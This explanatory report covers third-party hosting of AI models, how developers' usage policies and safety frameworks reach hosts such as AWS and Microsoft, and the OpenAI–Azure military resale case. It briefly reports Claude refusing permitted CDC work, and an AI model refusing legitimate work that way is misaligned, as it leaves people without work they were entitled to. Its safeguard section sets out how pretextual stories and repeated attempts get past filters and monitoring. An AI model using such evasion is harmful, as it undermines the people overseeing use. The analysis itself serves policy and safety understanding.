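# Third-party hosting of AI models and developers' stated safety limits

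## Who stands between an AI developer and the user

Third-party hosting means that a company or agency other than the developer, the company that trained the AI model, runs the model for its users. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta publish limits on what people may do with their models and state what safeguards must be in place, but many customers never deal with the developer. Some rent the model from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. Others use it inside a product built by another firm, or work for a contractor to whom the developer gave access for a particular job. The developer may then be unable to see whether a user is breaking its limits, and the organisation that can see this may not have committed to those limits itself.

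### Weights, hosts and the path of a request

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, the developer's software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model better predicts what comes next in a text. After training, the weights stay the same unless somebody trains the model further. They can be stored as a file, and anyone with a copy, the right software and enough specialised hardware can run the model. Running a model, or hosting it, means loading the weights onto computers and using them to calculate answers to users' requests. The host is the company or agency whose computers do this. It may be different from the developer and from the company that bills the user.

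Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its cloud service for AI models, describes the steps between a user's question and the answer. An application sends the question to the service as a prompt, sometimes after adding relevant documents. Classifiers, which are models built to recognise harmful text or images, check the prompt. The main model then generates an answer, and the classifiers check that too. They assign a severity level to what they find, and the service filters the output according to configured thresholds. All of this happens while the user waits, and the model itself stores nothing from the exchange.

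Microsoft also runs slower abuse monitoring alongside the filters, looking for recurring patterns in a customer's traffic. When signs of misuse appear, the system may select a sample of prompts and answers for review, first by other AI models and then, where necessary, by Microsoft employees. Microsoft can then restrict or suspend the account. Filtering, logging, monitoring and suspension are serving-layer safeguards, which means the host runs them around the model. A developer that is not the host learns about a request only what the host passes on.

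### Six arrangements

Rules about training apply most obviously to the developer, but rules about a model in use could apply to several parties. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments and companies could supervise models in use, Ansari (2026) points out that the developer who trains a model is often not the deployer who serves it, and that neither is the user who sends the requests. In practice, these roles combine in at least six ways.

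The simplest arrangement is the developer's own service. A company that buys access to Anthropic's Claude models through Anthropic's API (the interface to which other software sends requests) deals only with Anthropic, which controls the weights, processes the requests, writes the terms and can suspend the account. Even here, Anthropic depends on vendors, and its commercial terms provide for the case in which a vendor cuts off a service Anthropic needs and customers lose access as a result.

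**A cloud host can offer a model under the developer's terms.** Claude is also available on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers rent models from many developers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic, not AWS, as the seller of Claude. Customers accept an August 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms, along with its Usage Policy and list of supported countries. Anthropic may suspend customers it reasonably believes are breaking these rules. AWS (2025) also applies its own Responsible AI Policy to its machine-learning services, expressly including third-party models, so users must follow both companies' rules.

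AWS, however, holds the weights and the requests. AWS's *Data protection* says that a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one for each developer in each region. Developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic can therefore forbid a use and suspend the customer, but it cannot read the traffic that would reveal the breach and has to rely on other information. Customers must submit a one-time usage form before they first use an Anthropic model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). The commercial terms also require them to answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about who they are and what they are doing. Anthropic may also be able to learn from metadata, which is information about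 a request rather than its content. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a summary of changes to online terms, lists a June 2026 amendment under which AWS may notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to its models, though the summary is weaker evidence than the terms themselves.

AWS staff generally cannot read Bedrock traffic either, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions for newer models. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its employees may review whatever the classifiers flag. Some eligible business customers are exempt from this retention until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS's *Data retention* says some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models. AWS does not share the reviewed content with the developer.

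Anthropic's and AWS's documents are not entirely consistent about Anthropic's access to requests sent through Bedrock. In an archived version of its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic reserves a right to retain and review requests to models it designates as "Covered Models", including requests that arrive through a cloud platform. An apparently older version of AWS's *Data retention* described a setting that let Bedrock share such data with developers. AWS now labels that setting as legacy and states that it shares nothing. Most likely, Anthropic reserved a right that Bedrock does not currently let it exercise, though either company could change its side of the arrangement.

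**A cloud host may sell a developer's models under its own terms.** Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models through a service long known as Azure OpenAI. It runs the models in its own data centres, and OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts or the models' answers. The licence is part of the customer's agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft also sets the rules of conduct, and its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (version 2.0, April 2025) allows it to withdraw the service from a violator at its sole discretion.

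A developer can still gain rights under a host's contract with its customers. Microsoft's model-specific terms apply xAI's acceptable use policy to customers of xAI's Grok models and give xAI the right to enforce it. Meta has the same right to enforce a set of restrictions on its Llama models. Microsoft lists no comparable terms for OpenAI, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's usage policy applied to a buyer such as the Pentagon when it bought access through Azure.

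The platform where a customer finds a model does not reliably show which of these arrangements applies. For some partner models on Azure, Microsoft hosts the model while the developer sets the licence terms and the price, much as on Bedrock. Anthropic, however, apparently runs Claude on infrastructure it manages itself, while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to a user's summary of the documentation on Microsoft's help site, Microsoft Learn. A customer who picks two models from one Microsoft catalogue may therefore be sending prompts to two different hosts.

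A government agency may reach a developer's model through an integrator, a firm that builds the model into its own product and supplies that product to customers. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced such an arrangement with AWS to serve US intelligence and defence agencies. Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 model families, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, built them into its AI Platform. The integration used Amazon SageMaker, a managed AWS service, and ran in a Palantir environment that AWS supported.

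That environment held Impact Level 6 accreditation from the Defense Information Systems Agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector* explains that systems at this level may process data classified up to "Secret", one step below "Top Secret". Accreditation largely explains why the chain included so many companies. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted that contractors need it to provide software for sensitive government work, which favours companies that have already been through the process. An agency analyst thus used Palantir's software, which relied on Anthropic's model, hosted on AWS. The companies did not state in their announcement who could read the requests, whose terms bound the agencies or who could switch the model off. These questions became somewhat more important when Anthropic and the Pentagon later quarrelled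 over Claude.

Integrators may alter the models they pass on. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, a news analysis, lists fourteen partners through which Meta made its Llama models available for US national security work. One of them, Scale AI, trained Llama 3 further for tasks such as planning military operations and called the result Defense Llama. Government users of Defense Llama therefore had a model whose final weights came from Scale AI rather than Meta.

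**A vendor or test contractor** is a firm or person paid to do work for a developer or a government, with whatever access to a model the work gives. Unpaid outside testers are in much the same position. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test early versions for dangerous abilities. OpenAI reported in the model's system card, its published safety documentation, that the group could not train the model further and did not have the final version. In cases like this the developer keeps the weights, but the outsider may work with a model that no ordinary customer can reach.

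**An independent host** can stand between the user and the developer of an open-weight model, which is a model whose weights the developer has published so that others can run it without asking for a copy. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen3 models on Bedrock in its own name, and the additional terms for the customer are mostly links to Alibaba's public licences. AWS sells OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Bedrock the same way, with a public licence and a short usage policy.

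How much the host controls depends on how the customer runs the model. For DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, AWS describes several routes, from a marketplace listing on Bedrock to running smaller versions directly on rented machines. AWS also describes controls that let a company block its own staff from using DeepSeek models, but these do not cover copies that someone has imported or runs directly on rented machines. When a customer rents the machines, AWS still owns the hardware, but its role is closer to supplying equipment than to running the model.

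The table compares one example of each arrangement on four questions. A party "holds" the weights if it has a copy, whether or not it owns the model.

| Arrangement and example | Who holds the weights? | Who sees the requests? | Whose terms bind the user? | Who can cut access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service: Claude through Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
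| Cloud host under the developer's terms: Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic and AWS | AWS's systems, and for some models AWS reviewers; Anthropic does not receive the content | Anthropic's, together with AWS's own policies | Anthropic and AWS, each under its own terms |
| Cloud host under its own terms: OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | OpenAI and Microsoft | Microsoft; OpenAI does not | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
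| Government network through an integrator: Claude in Palantir's platform | Anthropic, with a copy in Palantir's environment on AWS | No answer in the 2024 announcement | No answer in the 2024 announcement | No answer in the 2024 announcement |
| Vendor or tester: Alignment Research Center with early GPT-4 | OpenAI | The tester, and OpenAI as host | Those of the access agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI |
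| Independent host of an open-weight model: Qwen3 on Amazon Bedrock | Anyone who downloads them, including AWS | AWS's systems; Alibaba does not | AWS's, with Alibaba's public licence | AWS on Bedrock; nobody for all copies |

Anthropic has a contractual right to suspend a Bedrock customer, but the machines belong to AWS, so a suspension presumably takes effect only when AWS's systems carry it out. Ansari's findings suggest that this dependence on the host is general. Fifteen of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in use already have a commercial technical basis, but they are ready only where the deployer cooperates. Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

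### The limits at issue

A stated constraint is any limit a developer has announced on the use, release or protection of its models. It may be a usage policy, the developer's published rules on what customers may do, such as the one Claude customers on Bedrock accept. A safety framework is a published promise about the safeguards the developer itself will have in place when its models reach given levels of capability. A contract term is a duty one party owes another under a particular agreement. For instance, Microsoft's customers agree not to use Llama for military purposes, and Meta may enforce that term against them.

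Developers' stated safety limits do not all bind the same people. A customer who has accepted only Microsoft's terms has not thereby accepted OpenAI's usage policy, and a host that receives a model's weights does not automatically take on the developer's safety framework. Some of a developer's limits may therefore not apply when someone else runs its model.

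## Whether a developer's promise covers a model sold by a partner

Until January 2024, OpenAI's published rules banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". But by June 2023, Microsoft was offering the same models to US government customers, including the Department of Defense, under its own terms. Whether this got around OpenAI's ban depends on what OpenAI had promised and to whom.

### Five questions about a commitment

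A commitment is a promise to keep to a stated constraint. Five questions help to settle whether it still applies when a partner sells the model:

1. Who makes the promise?
2. To whom do they make it?
3. Does it concern selling the model, enabling others to get it, or using it?
4. Which models does it concern?
5. Who can enforce it?

Whether a developer's promise covers a partner's sale depends on whether the promise concerns selling, enabling or using the model. A developer that promises not to sell to armies can keep that promise even if a cloud company sells the model to an army under licence. If the developer has promised not to enable military use, granting that licence would seem to break the promise. A rule against military use binds only the people who have accepted it, unless the developer has also promised to make everyone else follow it.

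Usage policies and safety frameworks give different answers to the five questions.

| Question | Usage policy | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | The customer, by accepting the developer's terms | The developer |
| To whom? | The developer | The public, with no particular person as the other party |
| About which act? | Using the model | Training, releasing and protecting the model |
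| About which models? | Those the customer gets under the developer's terms | Those that reach stated levels of capability |
| Who can enforce it? | The developer, usually by suspending the account | Mainly the developer itself, unless a law adds other means |

A safety framework is based on what a model can do, which is the same on Microsoft's computers as on OpenAI's, whereas a usage policy depends on whose terms the customer accepted. The case for applying the framework to a model that a partner runs is therefore stronger than the case for applying the usage policy, though outsiders have less power to enforce the framework.

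The table leaves out the promise a developer may be making to the public when it publishes its usage policy. People who never signed anything may reasonably take the policy as a statement of what the developer will allow. Most of the disagreement about OpenAI's military ban concerns this implied promise.

### What happened on Azure in 2023

OpenAI's ban on military use was fairly plain. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reported that the company's list of forbidden uses included "military and warfare" and high-risk government decision-making. OpenAI reserved the right to ask violators to make changes and to suspend or terminate their accounts. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, recalls that the company prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she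 also argues that AI companies keep such policies vague to preserve their leaders' options.

In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies, told a conference that he expected technology like ChatGPT to help the agency's analysts. When The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would apply its policy to such a case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

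Three months later Microsoft opened its Azure OpenAI service to customers of Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies. A Bloomberg report carried by Data Center Knowledge listed GPT-4 and GPT-3 as the available models and the Defense Department as an Azure Government customer. It also reported that the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, would experiment with the models.

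A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop, in *AI models will soon be trained with data*, that the centre was working with Microsoft and other companies to get more out of its scientific and technical research. The spokesperson added that Microsoft's service gave the department a parity with commercial products that it had previously been unable to reach. This is good evidence of a plan to use the models, made public while OpenAI's ban was in force, but it does not establish that anyone at the centre used them.

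According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, unnamed sources told WIRED, in a report published in March 2026, that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the service became available to the US government that year and was subject to Microsoft's terms of service. The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure* adds that Microsoft declined to confirm whether the Pentagon had used it. It also reports that OpenAI employees were unsure at the time whether the company's ban covered Microsoft's service, and that some noticed Pentagon officials visiting the San Francisco offices.

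Microsoft also told WIRED that the service had no approval for "top secret" government work until 2025. This is true but does not answer the allegation, since an experiment need not involve secret data. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the Pentagon's authorisation for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified data, to September 2024. Authorisation for secret data followed in February 2025, so if Pentagon staff tested the models in 2023, they probably used public or less sensitive material.

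+972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reports that the Israeli army began buying GPT-4 through Azure in August 2023, about five months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. An Associated Press investigation based on internal company data separately confirmed that the army bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) found that by March 2024 the army was using Microsoft and OpenAI's AI at nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Some of that growth came after the ban ended, and the data did not show which OpenAI models the army used. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military.

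Microsoft was also promoting military uses well beyond research. In October 2023, one of its employees gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reported that one slide proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems. Commanders use these systems to follow a battle and coordinate artillery, air strikes and troop movements. Microsoft listed this among "common" uses, but told the Intercept that it was only a potential use and that work had not begun.

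Commenting on the slide, Microsoft said that its own policies would govern any Pentagon use of an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI said that it had taken no part in the pitch and had sold the Pentagon no tools, but added that its policies prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. If Microsoft was right, OpenAI's policies did not apply to the Pentagon when it used the tools through Microsoft.

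OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy on 10 January 2024. It kept a rule against using its service to harm people, such as by developing or using weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) describes the change as part of a larger rewrite, which OpenAI said would make the policy clearer and more readable. OpenAI later explained that it wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

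It is well established that OpenAI banned military use of its models, that Microsoft offered the models to the US military while the ban was in force, and that Microsoft applied its own terms. Leaked documents are evidence of the Israeli purchase. The claim that the Pentagon ran experiments in 2023 depends on WIRED's unnamed sources, although the Pentagon's announced plan makes it quite plausible.

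### The argument that OpenAI's ban was avoided

The journalist Jack Poulson, who found the seminar slides, thinks the case is straightforward. Poulson, in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, writes that Microsoft was pitching violations of OpenAI's public ban about three months before OpenAI dropped it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI announced that people must not use its models for military purposes.
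2. Microsoft could license the same models on its own terms, which contained no such ban.
3. Military customers got the models from Microsoft while OpenAI's ban stood.
4. A developer's ban covers what the developer enables through a partner as well as what it sells itself.

If all four are true, military customers got around the ban, and OpenAI let a partner provide the means.

OpenAI announced a ban, but its scope is unclear. The ban applied to uses rather than customers, and OpenAI had listed "military and warfare" under activity with a high risk of physical harm. A tool for searching old research reports is military in that the Pentagon owns it, but it seems to pose little physical risk. Army Technology quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying it was "not clear" whether the old wording would have allowed beneficial projects such as the one with DARPA.

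This defence has limits. Almost any reading of the ban would have covered generating images to train a battle management system or helping an army choose targets. The defence also came rather late. When the Intercept asked about an intelligence agency in May 2023, OpenAI did not say that some government work was acceptable.

**Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models on its own terms.** Microsoft said so in 2024 and 2026, and OpenAI has behaved as if it agreed. In 2024 the US military's Africa Command sought to buy Microsoft's Azure services because they included OpenAI's tools. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) reports that OpenAI denied having a partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft.

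It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have insisted on its ban. The Hans India describes Microsoft's licence as broad, but the answer depends on the agreement's exact wording. A developer that has given away the right to control resale cannot simply take it back when it objects to a customer. But companies can write a developer's rules into a resale agreement, as Microsoft's terms for xAI's and Meta's models show. Databricks, another software company that offers AI models, reproduces OpenAI's *Usage Policies* in its own documentation.

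Military customers very probably got access. The Israeli purchase is the strongest example because leaked documents date it to the period of the ban. The Pentagon's alleged experiments would be a second example, but the evidence for them is weaker.

Later purchases do not support the argument, although people often mention them alongside the 2023 events. Africa Command's document dates from September 2024. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes an August 2024 partnership through which Microsoft and Palantir would offer GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies on classified networks. By then OpenAI had dropped the general ban, so only its narrower rules on weapons and harm could have applied. OpenAI has since made agreements directly with the Pentagon.

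**The main disagreement is over whether a ban covers what a developer enables.** OpenAI's defenders can reply that a usage policy is only a term of sale, and OpenAI's contracts support this view. Its *Terms of Use* (2023, archived copy) applied to people who used the services of OpenAI or its affiliates, and incorporated the usage policies. Its *Business terms* (2023) likewise dealt with the relationship between OpenAI and its own customer. The penalty for breaking the rules was losing an OpenAI account, which a Pentagon office buying from Microsoft did not need.

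On this view, nobody broke a promise, because the Pentagon had not accepted OpenAI's policy and Microsoft was exercising a licence. Similarly, in other industries, a manufacturer may refuse to deal with a certain buyer while its distributor continues to sell to that buyer under a separate agreement.

The reply is strong as a matter of contract, but OpenAI did not describe its policy to the public in those terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) applied to "all users of OpenAI’s models, tools, and services", according to an unofficial copy dated that February. Somebody using GPT-4 on Azure is using an OpenAI model. An ordinary reader would have concluded that the military could not use GPT-4, and would have had no reason to suspect that this depended on which company sold access to it.

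OpenAI also had several chances to correct this impression. Microsoft's offer to government customers was in the news from June 2023. OpenAI gave a presentation at the October seminar where Microsoft showed its slides, so it evidently knew that the Pentagon was a potential customer for its technology, even if it knew nothing about Microsoft's pitch. One sentence in the policy, saying that Microsoft's rules covered the models Microsoft sold, would have been enough. Instead, OpenAI kept citing its own policies when journalists asked about sales through Microsoft.

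OpenAI's treatment of ordinary customers makes the gap more noticeable. Its 2023 business terms forbade them to buy, sell or transfer API keys (the codes that give software access to OpenAI's service) to or from a third party. OpenAI therefore understood that a customer might give someone else access this way, and it banned the practice for all its direct customers. Microsoft's much larger resale business had separate rules.

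A statement from February 2026 further complicates the view that OpenAI's rules are just terms of sale. Shoker recounts that OpenAI, asked about a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used its open-weight models, said the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. People can use such models without buying them from OpenAI. OpenAI can reconcile the two positions by saying that its rules apply wherever a user has accepted them, since it publishes its gpt-oss models with a usage policy attached. But this also means that OpenAI can attach conditions to a model that others run, and that leaving them out of Microsoft's licence was a commercial choice.

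The argument therefore succeeds only in part. OpenAI probably did not break a contractual promise, and there is no good evidence that it used Microsoft deliberately to escape its own rules. Poulson calls Microsoft's sales violations, which assumes that the policy bound Microsoft or its customers, but the contracts suggest that it bound neither. OpenAI did let the public believe the ban was wider than it was, though. Resale defeated the ban's purpose if that was to keep OpenAI's models out of warfare. If OpenAI only wanted to avoid having armies as its own customers, the ban worked, but the company should have said that it did not cover sales by partners.

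After the January 2024 rewrite, OpenAI's *Usage policies* set rules for "all our services" and stated that using those services meant agreeing to the rules. This wording is closer to what OpenAI's contracts can deliver than a claim about all users of its models. But a reader would still need to know that Azure OpenAI, despite its name, is Microsoft's service.

Resale also makes a developer's military business harder for outsiders to follow. In October 2024 the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI work. Lazzaro notes that OpenAI was not among the named contractors but might have been supplying models to companies that were. A journalist who checked OpenAI's promises against a list of its contracts could easily have missed any sales made through those companies.

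### OpenAI's block on China

OpenAI and Microsoft's policies differed again in 2024, over access from China. In June OpenAI told developers there that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries and territories it did not support. Microsoft said that nothing had changed for its customers. Eligible customers in China could still use Azure OpenAI through models running in regions outside the mainland.

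The commercial arrangement was the same as in the military case. A person whom OpenAI would not serve could use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers if Microsoft accepted them as a customer. If the argument about the military ban depended only on that fact, it would apply equally here.

It applies less well because OpenAI had promised less. OpenAI's list of supported countries covered where it would provide its own service, not which uses of its models were too harmful for anyone. The block on API traffic also applied to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI carried it out as announced. Nobody who read the notice closely would have taken it as a promise about Azure, and Microsoft said openly that its service would continue.

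The block did not keep advanced American models away from Chinese companies, because the companies best able to use such models were also the most likely to qualify as Microsoft customers. That is an objection to the block as a security measure, but it does not show that OpenAI broke its word. A partner's sales undermine a developer's commitment only to the extent that the developer promised a result, such as "no military use", rather than a limit on its own business.

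### Safety frameworks and partner-run models

Safety frameworks usually promise that a model with dangerous capabilities will have adequate safeguards. If a cloud company offers the same model with weaker safeguards, a malicious user can go there instead, and the developer's precautions on its own service achieve little.

Anthropic addressed this explicitly in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set criteria for releasing models that needed a stricter level of protection, known as ASL-3. For example, the safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic had to monitor whether they were working. Anthropic also committed to documenting how its models would meet the criteria even when a partner deployed them with different safeguards.

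Anthropic's promise differs from OpenAI's military ban when judged by the five questions. Anthropic made the promise itself, to the public, so it applied regardless of which terms a Bedrock customer had accepted. The clause expressly included models hosted by a partner, so Anthropic could not answer a complaint about safeguards on Bedrock by referring the questioner to AWS, the way OpenAI referred questions about Africa Command to Microsoft.

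The clause required Anthropic to explain how a partner's arrangements would meet the same criteria, but it did not promise that every partner would use the same filters or let Anthropic read customers' requests. On Bedrock, where Anthropic cannot see the traffic, any explanation would have to rely heavily on AWS's classifiers and reviewers. Allowing for different safeguards seems sensible, since identical ones may be impossible on a classified network or in a service that guarantees privacy. But the promise's value depends on how thoroughly Anthropic checks what its partners do.

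Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in 2025, covers models that Amazon has developed. When Amazon hosts Claude, the relevant promise about dangerous capabilities is therefore Anthropic's, although Amazon operates many of the safeguards. This division is reasonable as long as the developer's framework covers models run by partners. If it does not, a large cloud company could sell a model without its own framework or the developer's applying to that service.

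OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both link safeguards to what a model can do, and require them before deployment. How far they reach therefore depends partly on what "deployment" means, which a clause like Anthropic's would make clear. If it includes giving a model to a cloud host for sale, the developer must consider the host's safeguards first. If it means only the developer's own service, a partner could offer the same model with less protection without the developer breaking its promise. The broader meaning fits the frameworks' purpose much better, because the danger comes from the model's abilities, which are the same whoever sells it.

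Even a clear clause gives outsiders little power to enforce it. A customer who breaks a usage policy can lose their account, but a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has neglected its partners' safeguards has no contract to rely on. Anthropic can also remove the clause whenever it chooses by rewriting the policy.

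## Which safeguards travel with a model and which stay behind

A promise like Anthropic's, which covers models run by partners, is useful only if somebody operates the safeguards on the partner's machines. Some safeguards are part of the model's weights, so every copy includes them. Others are separate programs and procedures, which exist only where a host has set them up.

### Three powers of control

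Control over a model in use consists of three separate powers. The first is to see how people use the model, by reading the requests and answers or at least some record of the activity. The second is to shape its answers, for example by training it or blocking part of its output. The third is to stop its use, by cutting off a customer or shutting the model down.

Different parties can hold these powers, and one power is often of little use without another. On Bedrock, for example, Anthropic may order a customer's suspension but cannot itself see which customers to suspend. A contractual right counts as a power only if its holder can act on it or rely on someone else to do so.

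A developer can shape a model's answers before handing the model over, and the effect lasts after the handover. But the developer can monitor and stop use only while it has a connection to the machines running the model or the host's cooperation.

### The safeguards one by one

When a developer trains a model to decline certain requests, that tendency becomes part of the weights and travels with the model. A copy on AWS's computers should therefore refuse roughly what the developer's own copy refuses. This can inconvenience customers with unusual needs. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) attributes the refusals to the agency's use of the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, a version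 for national security customers. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

A developer can also train different versions of a model for different customers, as with Claude Gov. When a host receives a more permissive version, the model's refusals are weaker from the start, even if the host changes nothing.

System instructions are text that an application adds before the user's request, such as an instruction to discuss only the company's products. They are not in the model's weights. Whoever builds the application usually writes them, and on Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Azure that is the customer. If a developer relies on system instructions to make its own chat application safer, a customer who reaches the same model through an API does not get them. Such instructions are also a fairly weak safeguard, because whoever writes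 them can just as easily write the opposite.

The host runs the input and output filters, as on Azure and Bedrock. A developer can give a host its filtering software or require a certain standard, but the host still has to switch the filters on and keep them running. According to the court, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt and cannot affect the answer.

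Logging and monitoring also depend on whoever handles the traffic. An independent host may choose to keep no logs, and then nobody can investigate incidents afterwards.

Account suspension works only within one service. If Microsoft suspends an Azure customer, OpenAI does not automatically learn the customer's name. Unless the companies share this information, each host has to identify the same abuser independently.

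**Updates reach different hosts at different times.** If a developer discovers an easy way around its model's refusals and trains a better version, it can replace the model on its own service at once, but a partner's copy keeps the weakness until the partner installs the update. Hosts can usually change filters faster because filter changes do not require new weights.

The weights need protection from theft wherever a copy exists. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards against catastrophic misuse and theft. In a reply to the post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, someone writing for Anthropic said that the company extended these protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud. This assurance is rather weak because the writer had created an account to post the reply and declined to discuss particular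 partnerships.

The table shows who operates each safeguard. Outside testers mostly fall under the first column, since the developer usually hosts the model they test.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Claude on Bedrock | OpenAI models on Azure | Claude on classified networks | Open-weight model run by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Original developer, unless somebody retrains the model |
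| System instructions | Customer, or the developer in its own applications | Customer | Customer | Probably the integrator or the agency | Whoever runs the model |
| Filters | Developer | AWS | Microsoft | None from Anthropic that can block | The host, if anyone |
| Logging and monitoring | Developer | AWS | Microsoft | The government or its partners | The host, if anyone |
| Account suspension | Developer | AWS, sometimes on Anthropic's decision | Microsoft | The government or its partners | The host, on its own service only |
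| Updates | Developer | Anthropic supplies, AWS installs | OpenAI supplies, Microsoft installs | Anthropic supplies; cloud provider and Pentagon approve | Whoever runs the model |

### What a missing layer costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the safeguards that stay behind. Suppose that users send 1,000 harmful requests to a model. Its trained refusals stop 90% of them, which leaves 100. The host's filters stop 95% of those 100, so 5 get through:

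1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5

If another host runs the same weights without filters, 100 requests get through, twenty times as many as with filters. If a host runs a variant that refuses only 20% of harmful requests, also without filters, 800 get through. Filters would reduce that to 40, provided they still stopped 95% of the requests the model didn't refuse.

| Harmful requests that get through, out of 1,000 (invented numbers) | With filters | Without filters |
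|---|---|---|
| Model refuses 90% | 5 | 100 |
| Model refuses 20% | 40 | 800 |

Multiplying the rates assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, meaning that the filters are as good at catching requests that got past the refusals as they are at catching harmful requests in general. This is probably too optimistic. For example, the filters might miss 50 of the 1,000 requests when tested alone. If those misses are spread evenly, only 5 are among the 100 requests that the model would answer. But if all 50 are among those 100, 50 harmful requests get through, even though each safeguard's score is the same.

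The model and the filter tend to fail together because the same false story can fool both. For example, a user might present a request for attack code as a test of their own company's network. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* argues that checks of a user's intent, filters and defences that ask follow-up questions all share this weakness, because they judge evidence that an attacker can copy from a legitimate user. If the argument is right, a second filter of the same kind adds less than the multiplication suggests. A host that has checked who its customers are has information that is harder to fake.

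Monitoring and suspension matter partly because attackers try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the filters, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after ten attempts would reduce this to about 5%. A host with good filters but no monitoring may therefore be less safe than its filter scores suggest.

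### Claude on classified networks

The US military's use of Claude is an unusually well-documented case of a model running outside its developer's control, because Anthropic and the government argued about it in court. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department argued, among other things, that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

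Anthropic answered that this was impossible. In a sworn declaration that March, executive Thiyagu Ramasamy wrote that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'". He also said that Anthropic's staff could not log into the department's systems to make changes. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes the declaration.

According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentator's account of the case, Ramasamy also said that Anthropic loses access to the model once it has delivered it to the cloud provider. He compared changing the weights to changing a cake that a restaurant has already served, which the chef can only do by baking another. The cloud provider and the department's security reviewers must approve the new version of the model before it can replace the old one.

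In April Anthropic repeated the argument before a federal appeals court in Washington. In a 96-page filing, the company said it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Axios reported that Anthropic also said it could not see how Claude was used there and that the Pentagon could test its models before deploying them.

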